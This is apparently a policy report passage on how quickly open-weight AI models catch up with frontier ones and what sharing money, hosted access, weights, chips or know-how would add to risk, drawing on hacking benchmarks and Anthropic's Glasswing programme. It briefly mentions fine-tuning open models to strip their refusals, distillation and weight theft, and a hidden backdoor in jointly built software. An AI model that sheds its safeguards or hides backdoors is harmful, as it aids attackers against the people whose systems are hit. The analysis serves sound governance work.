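The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Most studies count from the day a closed model went on sale, but its developer had it earlier. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so counting from the announcement would add almost four months to any lag measured against it. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Some of the strongest systems never go on general sale. Anthropic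 offers Mythos, a version of its Claude Fable model without the safeguards against hacking, only to organisations it has vetted. If an agreement gave members such systems as soon as they existed, the members would have a longer head start than the published lags suggest.

Followers also finish their models before they publish them, which partly offsets this. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the lag was at least eleven days shorter for Moonshot than for someone waiting to download the weights.

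### Looking back and looking ahead

All the lags in the table are backward-looking. They give the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches. A government about to share a new model needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long it will be before an open model matches the new one.

If F(t) is the best closed score at time t and O(t) is the best open score, the backward-looking gap is the number b for which F(t − b) = O(t). The forward-looking gap is the number f for which O(t + f) = F(t). The two gaps are equal if both groups improve at the same steady pace, but otherwise they can differ a great deal. For example, if open models are eight points behind and the frontier took four months to climb those eight points, b is four months. Open models that gain two points a month will also need four months to reach today's frontier, but they will need eight months at one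 point a month and two months at four points a month.

Only b can be measured today. UK AISI's result covers progress up to February 2026, and the institute declines to predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April. A state would most want to receive a model that makes an unusually large jump, but an average of past lags is the weakest guide to how soon followers will match such a model.

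Averages of past gaps are also biased, because a gap enters the record only when a follower closes it. If followers match nine capabilities in four months each and never match the tenth, the average lag for completed cases is still four months. Researchers can fairly compare today's average with last year's, since both leave out gaps that haven't closed, but they can't treat the average as an upper limit on how long the next capability will take to spread.

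### Kimi K3 and the hardest tasks

A short average lag can leave out a lot, as Kimi K3 shows. When it was released, it was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. A week later, the UK and US governments' AI institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Their main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that contains it and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, starting with triggering the faulty code and making the program crash. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses on the target.

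Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of cyberattack ability, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 did not reach the highest stage, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 earned its whole score from lower stages, such as crashing the browser, which are of little use to an attacker who wants control of someone's computer.

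The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on the simulated company network that UK AISI had used for GLM-5.2. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The two strongest models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it once.

A 10% success rate is still useful to an attacker because a program can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately included route to the goal.

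The size of the gap is uncertain, because the results were preliminary and Kimi K3's overall hacking score was based on ExploitBench alone. Zero successes in 41 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of a few per cent. More importantly, the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal choosing between the models in July 2026 therefore faced a smaller gap than 32% against 76%, and might have found Kimi K3 more useful. A state that received an American model without safeguards would have gained the full difference.

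The gap on this benchmark may have narrowed quickly. On 14 August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and had slightly beaten Mythos 5 at finding flaws and confirming that they were real. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified these figures. In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview, the April model, at 57%. If Z.ai's score would hold up in CAISI's set-up, an open-weight developer came close to matching one of the spring's large jumps in about four months. Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag for GLM-5.3 is a better guide to its overall hacking ability, because it comes from an outside organisation and is based on an index rather than the developer's own results on one test.

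### Has China caught up?

Many people drew the opposite conclusion from the Chinese releases of 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that China has caught up. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (Korea Times, 2026) cites a Stanford report as evidence that China appears to be erasing the American lead. It also quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

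The same article reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. The gap therefore looks smallest on the day a follower releases a model. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people still describe China as catching up or even winning. Qian attributes this to anxiety about losing a race and to the habit of mistaking ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

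For many kinds of paid work, though, Fedasiuk's reading is close to correct. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. GLM-5.3 can also do some harmful work, despite being half a year behind the frontier. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used it to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

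A follower's danger therefore depends on whether it has the capability that a particular kind of harm requires, and its rank is a poor guide to that. Sharing a stronger model adds little for harms that today's open models already make possible, however far followers still trail the leaders. The premise that capability spreads anyway is weakest for harms that require slightly more capability than open models have, such as taking over an up-to-date browser as of July 2026.

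### How followers catch up

The simplest way for a developer to catch up is to continue training a model that another developer has openly released. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes its better hacking skills to longer training on more varied tasks. Anyone with enough chips and skill could have downloaded GLM-5.2 in June and attempted something similar.

Publication saves followers from having to find out for themselves what works. OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, but the model's release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek took 130 days to match the preview version with its R1 model, and it published its method along with the weights, so later followers could skip much of the search. Staff who change employers also carry unpublished know-how, including which experiments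 failed.

Distillation copies the results of training more directly. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then discards the bad answers and trains its own model to give responses similar to the rest. It can do all this through an ordinary customer account, without seeing the stronger model's weights. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models in this way. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation.

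The Decoder raises the possibility that distillation explains why Kimi K3 did so well on general tests and so badly at the top of ExploitBench. If an American model answers ordinary programming questions but refuses to write attacks, a developer that copies its answers will collect millions of examples of good programming and few of good attacks. Nobody outside Moonshot has shown that this happened. But if distillation works this way, followers will trail furthest in the areas where closed developers refuse most, which are also the most dangerous.

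A developer that relies on distillation must also wait until a stronger model goes on sale, and it can't copy a model that only vetted organisations may use. Providers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's written reasoning and watching for accounts that send suspiciously many questions. An agreement that handed out many new accounts would make copiers harder to detect, unless the provider monitored those accounts as closely as its others.

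Theft can remove the lag. A thief who copied the weights of an unreleased model would have it before any paying customer did, and because thieves rarely disclose what they have taken, the theft would not appear in the measured lags. Stolen training code or data would help less, because the thief would still need the chips and the time to train a model. Averages based on public releases may therefore overstate the lag for the few states with excellent spies, and those states could include the recipients that worry negotiators most.

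### Cheaper training and a moving frontier

Even a follower that copies nothing benefits from falling costs, as chips improve and researchers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

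Suppose the cost of any ability falls by two-thirds each year, and a leader spends $1 billion on a model while a follower spends $100 million. If the follower's budget doesn't change, it will reach the leader's present level in about 2.1 years, when the cost has fallen tenfold (the access effect). But by then the leader can spend the same $1 billion on a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start (the performance effect), so the follower is still 2.1 years behind. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that developers who spend heavily on computation will tend to discover new capabilities first and can keep their advantage even as older capabilities spread.

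The leader's advantage disappears where performance has a ceiling. Once a program plays a game perfectly, a richer developer can't build a better one, and everyone else eventually catches up. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over which dangerous tasks are like this. If some fixed level of ability is enough to help a terrorist make a known pathogen, followers will reach it and stay above it. But in a contest between attackers and defenders who both use the latest models, the outcome depends on who is ahead at the time.

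*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. More recent models suggest a faster fall, at least for followers. In the data Epoch AI published with its May 2026 measurement, DeepSeek's updated R1 (May 2025) has the same index score as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), about 142, but used about an eighth of the training computation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) scores 148, close to the 150 of GPT-5 (August 2025), and used less than a tenth of the computation. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and the scores are uncertain by several points.

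At the pace that Ho and colleagues found, an eightfold saving would take two years. DeepSeek achieved it in three months, so general progress in methods can't fully explain it. DeepSeek may have learned from others' publications or outputs, Anthropic may have used computation on qualities that the index doesn't measure, and the first developer to reach a level usually has to run experiments that later ones can skip. The short lags of recent years depend on borrowing from others' work as well as on falling costs, so followers that had to rely on falling costs alone would probably take longer.

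Followers' models have also become much cheaper to run. In 2026, UK AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt at its simulated network attack with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same attempt would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro didn't get as far in the network attack, but an attacker with a fixed budget could run it more than forty times as often as Opus 4.5 on tasks within its ability.

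### What could lengthen the lag

Two of the routes, renting chips abroad and distillation, became harder in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and a report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to such chips. In October, Anthropic explained how it had strengthened its defences against distillation. The Tom's Hardware article cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open models were three to six months behind, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months.

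The nine-month figure is a journalist's projection, and the evidence for a widening gap is mixed. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in November, it was only 64 days behind on the index that Raschka used. Tom's Hardware reports that it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index, whose methods had recently changed, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Converting that 18-point gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 47 on the new version of the index.

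Whether followers lag by two months or nine would matter a great deal to an agreement. If the monthly harm from a capability declines as e^(-t/6), as in the earlier illustration, a recipient that gets the capability two months early does about 28% of its ten-year harm during that head start. With a nine-month head start, the share is about 78%.

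## What each form of sharing gives that would not arrive anyway

The argument's second premise is that what followers make available, whether in two months or nine, is as useful for harm as what the agreement would share. This is nearly true for the weights of a model that open models already match, but false for chips and the weights of a frontier model. Hosted access may be less dangerous than the open model a recipient could download instead.

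### Money and finished applications

Unlike an AI model, cash doesn't spread through free copies. A country that would receive $100 million under an agreement would mostly go without it if there were no agreement. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. A cash-sharing clause therefore adds the whole sum, unless donors take it out of existing aid.

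The risk from sharing money depends on what the money buys. The computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost an estimated $78 million, so a large fund could in principle pay for a training run. But the buyer would still need engineers, a supplier with chips to sell and, in some countries, an American export licence. A donor can also pay households directly, so that the money doesn't fund data centres unless the government cuts its own welfare spending and buys chips with the savings.

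Finished applications are programs built for one job, such as identifying crop diseases from a photograph and answering in Hausa. A developer in Nigeria could build this on a free model today, but whether anyone does depends on whether farmers can pay. The clause therefore provides a product that might otherwise arrive years after the capability, or never. Most leading models work best for English speakers, and Dennis and colleagues think local developers may be more motivated to work on regional health and farming problems. The danger is small if the program can do only its one job, but if it is a thin layer over a general model, users may get it to do other things, and the risk is then the same as with hosted access.

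### Hosted access to a frontier model

Customers in most countries can already buy hosted access. In January 2025, OpenAI excluded seven UN member states from ChatGPT, including China, Russia and Iran, and Anthropic excluded nine from Claude. For customers in countries that aren't excluded, such as Ghana and Peru, an agreement would mainly lower the price or bring access to models that companies reserve for vetted organisations. It would give customers in excluded states a service that the company doesn't sell there.

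People in all these countries can also use open models. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the model's launch in July 2026, reports that Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It adds that Kimi K3 will answer many requests that Fable 5 refuses, so an attacker may get more help from Kimi K3.

Offering hosted access lowers the total risk only if something else changes too, for instance if the recipient agrees in return to stop releasing its own open models. An attacker who gains an account with Anthropic still has Kimi K3, an open model, and can send the innocent-looking parts of a project to Anthropic's stronger hosted model and the rest to Kimi. The clause gives the attacker whatever help the hosted model will provide that the open one can't, which is very little if the provider's refusals and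 monitoring work well.

A customer can also use hosted access to distill the model, and can keep the distilled model after the provider closes the account. But the provider can at least watch for distillation, which it can't do once it has handed over the weights.

### Old weights, and the hardware to run them

If open models already match a closed model, a recipient gains almost nothing from receiving the closed model's weights. Kimi K3's weights have been public since 27 July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. A treaty that gave members an equally capable model in December would do little harm and about as little good, because they could already download Kimi K3.

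People who have a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot released it in a format that uses about four bits for each, so the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory. A top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes, so just storing the model would take 44 of them. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide, gives a minimum of eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, and several linked machines for production traffic. Eight of the older H200 chips don't have enough memory, but *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account, describes running the model on 16 of them in two machines. For a service with many customers, Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips.

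A government or a large company can find 64 chips. Anyone else can pay by the token (a word or piece of a word) to use the model on someone else's servers, or wait for a smaller model of similar ability. In 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of six to twelve months for consumer hardware, based on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500. The largest of the small models in that comparison had about 33 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 85 times as large. People with ordinary computers are therefore waiting for developers to fit the same ability into a far smaller model. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The finding also predates the very large open models of 2026.

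Sharing old weights makes little difference if open models already match them. A recipient with the hardware could already have run an open model, and a recipient without it can't run the shared one either. Sharing makes more difference when open models match a closed model in general but not on some dangerous task. In July 2026, for instance, Kimi K3 was close to the leading models on general tests but far behind them at attacking browsers. An agreement that lets members share any model "already matched" by open ones should therefore require a match on each dangerous task as well as on an overall index.

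### Frontier weights

Without the clause, a recipient has no weights as good as a frontier model's until an open developer catches up, which takes about four months on Epoch AI's general index and longer for hacking. The clause gives the recipient the model that much sooner, without the provider's safeguards. The head start is longer for any ability that followers take much longer to match. Anyone who steals the weights from the recipient gets the same advantages, and under standing access the head start begins again with each new model.

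Hosted access to a model would serve a hospital or a software company almost as well as having the weights, so the benefit of having them is smaller than it looks. The weights do make a state independent of the provider, which can't read the state's questions, change the terms or cut it off. It is reasonable to want this independence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them. But the recipient's independence also leaves the provider unable to stop misuse.

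A state can get much of this independence more safely by running an open model on its own hardware. The model would be some months behind the frontier, which matters little for translating documents or answering patients' questions. The state could use hosted access for the few jobs that require the best model. Having frontier weights would mainly let it do those jobs independently too, which is worth most to armed forces and intelligence agencies.

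### Chips and data centres

Lags measured on open models are little help in predicting how soon a country will get chips, because chips can't be downloaded and are in short supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

What a country can buy also depends on American export rules, which changed twice in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China and Macau. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount that goes to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers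 to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A new BIS rule on exports of advanced chips took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Exporters already needed a licence to ship these chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS thinks present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion rule, which was still law in May.

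The November rule also covers renting. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this can apply to chips already installed abroad. A data centre in an allied country needs permission if it later starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company. An agreement could attach a similar condition to the chips it shares, though enforcing it would be harder than switching off a hosted model.

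About three-quarters of the world's countries still face no general licence requirement. Their obstacles are the price of chips, the electricity to run them and competition from richer buyers, so a sharing clause gives these countries more chips only if it pays for the chips or secures a place in the queue. A country on the restricted list could benefit from the licence itself. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows that the embargoed countries include some of the world's poorest, such as Afghanistan, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Without a sharing clause, these countries might wait indefinitely for a licence.

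The risk depends heavily on how many chips a country gets. The November rule allows a data centre to rent the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips to a company from an embargoed country before the new requirement applies, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the 16-chip arrangement described above, 750 H200s could run 46 copies of Kimi K3. But if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 750 chips would need more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old Diffusion rule. A grant of 750 chips would let a country use existing models heavily and adapt them for its own purposes, including harmful ones, but not compete at the frontier.

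Sharing chips also adds less harm than the total a recipient might do with them. Chips are scarce, so someone else would otherwise have bought them and might have used them to train a more dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues note that moving resources away from the leading developers could slow progress at the frontier, which would delay both new benefits and new risks.

A provider keeps more control if it rents out computing power than if it ships the chips. It can adjust the amount, stop the service, or classify customers' jobs to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Dennis and colleagues distinguish services that give customers direct use of the hardware from those that offer ready-made tools. A ministry that wants to run a translation service needs only the ready-made tools, and a grant limited to those would be harder to use for anything else.

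### Know-how and joint research

Much know-how spreads without any agreement. Moonshot published papers and code for two of the methods behind Kimi K3. In its experiments, one of these methods matched a standard design with 20% less training computation. Developers can read these papers whether or not their state joins the agreement. American and Chinese researchers also write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

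A sharing clause would add what developers don't publish, such as the exact recipe for a training run. It is hard to estimate how long followers would take to work out these details themselves, because outsiders can't tell when they have done so. Providers can't take the details back once they have shared them, and the details stay useful for longer than a single model does, since a better training method improves every model the recipient builds afterwards.

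People also carry know-how. Bucknall and colleagues cite Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in Beijing in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a leading Chinese AI company, and in 2015 one of its teams introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research. Both China and the rest of the world gained, over a period far longer than the lags measured in months. Training programmes may not help the country that hosts them. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 figure that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

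Some joint work on safety also makes models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind that people rate highly. The method makes a model both better behaved and more useful. Joint tests of whether a model could help with biological or nuclear weapons might reveal secrets about the weapons. A partner could also hide a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

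Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals may be able to cooperate more safely on methods for verifying compliance and on shared protocols. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. It could do this because the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. By the same reasoning, parties to an agreement could share a way to check what a data centre is doing without sharing how to train a better model.

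Negotiators can't judge each of these forms entirely on its own, because AI requires several resources at once. A country can make only limited use of chips without engineers, or of training data without chips. A recipient that already has free weights, published methods and good engineers may lack only computing power, in which case its ability to use the rest depends on what the agreement says about chips.

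### Do benefit and risk shrink together?

People who would do good with AI and people who would do harm with it are often waiting for different things, so the fact that capability would spread anyway may not reduce the benefit and harm of sharing alike.

A rural clinic needs four things before it can start: a capable model, the money to use it, an internet connection and a version that works in its patients' language. Suppose a good enough model is already free and the clinic can afford to use it, but without help the language version will take 36 months and the connection 60. An attacker in the capital has money and a connection, and lacks only a model that can break into an up-to-date browser, which a developer will release openly in nine months.

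Giving the country frontier weights today lets the attacker use the AI nine months earlier than they otherwise could, but doesn't help the clinic use it any sooner. Giving the country a connection and a language version today lets the clinic start 60 months earlier without speeding up the attacker. A transfer can therefore be both useless and dangerous, as some critics say, or both valuable and fairly safe, depending on what each user lacks.

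Price is one barrier to using AI in poorer countries. In early 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, which was at least 20% of average income in the countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. A month of moderate use of a leading model, defined as a million input tokens and a million output tokens, cost $18 at the time. When Kimi K3 launched in July 2026, it cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the same amount of use still cost $18, but the model was much better.

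*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of performance on various benchmarks has fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year. If that rate continued for two years, work that cost $18 in early 2025 would cost between 18 and 72 cents in early 2027, or less than 1% of monthly GDP per head in Ethiopia. A clinic that is content with older models will soon be able to afford them without a subsidy. But newer models often write far more text for each answer. On Artificial Analysis's tests, a task cost $0.95 with Kimi K3 at its highest setting and $2.75 with Fable 5, so $18 would pay for about 19 tasks with Kimi K3 or six with Fable 5.

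Internet access is improving more slowly than AI prices are falling, and people who are offline can't benefit from cheaper tokens. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study that Dennis and colleagues cite put the figure at 47% in the region's towns and 12% in the countryside, and another found that women were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Cables, phone masts, affordable devices and data in neglected languages could therefore bring large benefits that open-weight releases don't, while giving skilled attackers little they don't already have. Dennis and colleagues likewise judge that funding basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals is low-risk enough to start now. However, their figures measure barriers, not how much removing them would improve health or income.

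### Why older AI can still be dangerous

AI behind the frontier can sometimes do serious harm, contrary to an assumption in the case for sharing older AI. Each of Epoch AI's Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000, so a $20,000 grant of computing credit meant for a university would pay for about twenty. This matters little for a criminal gang that can already afford the attacks, but more for a skilled person who can't.

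Some harms depend more on volume than on skill. A government that wants to read millions of private messages needs only a mediocre model, which it already has through unaided spread, and enough computing power. If an agreement supplies computing power for public services, the government can also use it to read those messages. Dennis and colleagues list flexibility as an advantage of sharing compute, since recipients can use it to train, adapt or run whatever they like. That flexibility also allows them to use it for surveillance and fraud.

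The skills used for local adaptation can also be misused. An engineer who has learned to fine-tune an open model to answer in Amharic can use similar methods to remove its refusals. Published guides already teach this, so a training course may add little, but it adds something where few people have the skill.

These objections apply strongly to sharing general-purpose computing power, but only weakly to sharing narrow applications, language data and internet connections. They also give providers a reason to offer older models as a monitored hosted service, even though anyone can download something similar. The recipient's hospitals would then benefit from the models, and there would be no spare computing capacity for a surveillance agency to take over. The provider would have to pay for the monitoring, and some governments would refuse the offer because they don't want a foreign company watching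 how they use AI.

### The forms compared

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume a recipient with some engineers and some access to the internet.

| Form of sharing | Without the clause | How soon | What the clause adds | Added benefit | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Existing aid | Perhaps never | The whole sum, if donors don't cut other aid | High | Low, unless it pays for large-scale computing |
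| Finished applications | Whatever developers find profitable | Years, or never | Products for local languages and needs | High where people can get online | Low if the program does only one job |
| Hosted access to a frontier model | Paid access in most countries; open models everywhere | At once in most countries | Lower prices, and earlier or otherwise unavailable access | Moderate | Low to moderate, mainly through distillation |
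| Weights that open models already match | A similar free model | At once | Almost nothing | Very low | Very low, if the match includes dangerous tasks |
| Weights of a frontier model | Nothing equal until followers catch up | About four months in general, longer for hacking | A head start without safeguards, and independence | Moderate | High |
| Chips or data-centre capacity | What the country can afford and exporters may sell | From months to never | Computing power that lasts for years | High if engineers and electricity are available | Low to high, depending on quantity and control |
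| Training know-how and joint research | Published methods and existing collaboration | At once if published, otherwise unknown | Unpublished methods and experience, which no one can take back | Moderate to high | Low for verification, high for frontier training methods |

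## What defenders can do with a delay of months

Suppose an agreement gives a state a frontier model's weights five months before an open-weight developer matches them. The argument's third premise is that those extra months of access add little harm. For misuse, that depends mainly on what defenders do in the meantime. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a model good enough for the job, whether or not someone else has a better one. Holding such a model back for five months prevents five months of attacks, but it makes later attacks harder only if someone uses the time to fix the hospital's software.

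A delay of months helps defenders more in cyber security than in biology. In 2026, cyber defenders with early access fixed hundreds of flaws, though they found flaws much faster than they could fix them. In biology, a few months rarely change how well protected people are.

### Adaptation buffers and preparation time

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes two targets for AI policy. A frontier target concerns the best systems in existence, so governments can pursue it by watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack a power grid. That level gets cheaper to reach every year, so a government trying to deny it to everyone would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a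 nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until governments scrutinized anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

She concludes that permanent denial would be intrusive and ineffective, but that delay is worthwhile. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases, or by forecasting a dangerous capability earlier, for example by running trials of how much a model helps novices.

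UK AISI describes the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models as time to prepare. This idea is narrower than Toner's buffer because it concerns defenders who already have the best closed models and can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Toner's buffer can begin before such models exist, and many of the measures she suggests don't require them, such as training the staff of power and water companies, planning for recovery after a large attack, and stockpiling protective equipment. To start on all of these, a state needs only a warning and some money from an agreement.

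Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort such measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack. Avoidance makes people less able or less willing to try, for instance because they expect to go to prison. Defence makes the attempt fail. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds, as backup power does in a hospital. To adapt, a society has to assess the risk, compare responses, carry out the best ones and check that they work. Bernardi and colleagues warn that this can be slow even when the danger is well known, as when effective measures against smoking took decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes existing efforts to adapt to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

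A five-month delay therefore helps defenders a lot if they can finish something useful in that time, but very little if the work takes five years or nobody starts it. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short. For instance, someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave hosted access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage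 credits. The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it.

Finding flaws proved much easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By its count, far fewer serious flaws in those projects had been fixed than found.

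| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | about 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. If the unchecked flaws are real as often as the checked ones, the scan had found about 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 2%.

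A fix took two weeks on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws not yet fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix is available, so that users have time to install it. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on 7 April, a two-week repair and 45 days for updates would have dealt with it by early June. If the flaw had waited three months before anyone began to repair it, it would have remained open until September.

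Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the results suspicious. Almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. The low number of fixes partly reflects the date, since only half of the 90 days had passed. Anthropic also thought it had missed some unannounced fixes, but it conceded that maintainers were overloaded. UK AISI has since ranked Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in ability it has measured, but that result covers hacking in general, while Schneier's complaint was about finding flaws.

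Organisations that repaired their own code worked faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In June, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to an Epoch AI count cited in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

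Some of this work didn't need a restricted model. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were, but judging by their number, a country with good engineers and an ordinary subscription could already have done a great deal.

### When open models came close

The open models of June and July, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were still well behind Mythos Preview at hacking, but GLM-5.3 came much closer. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

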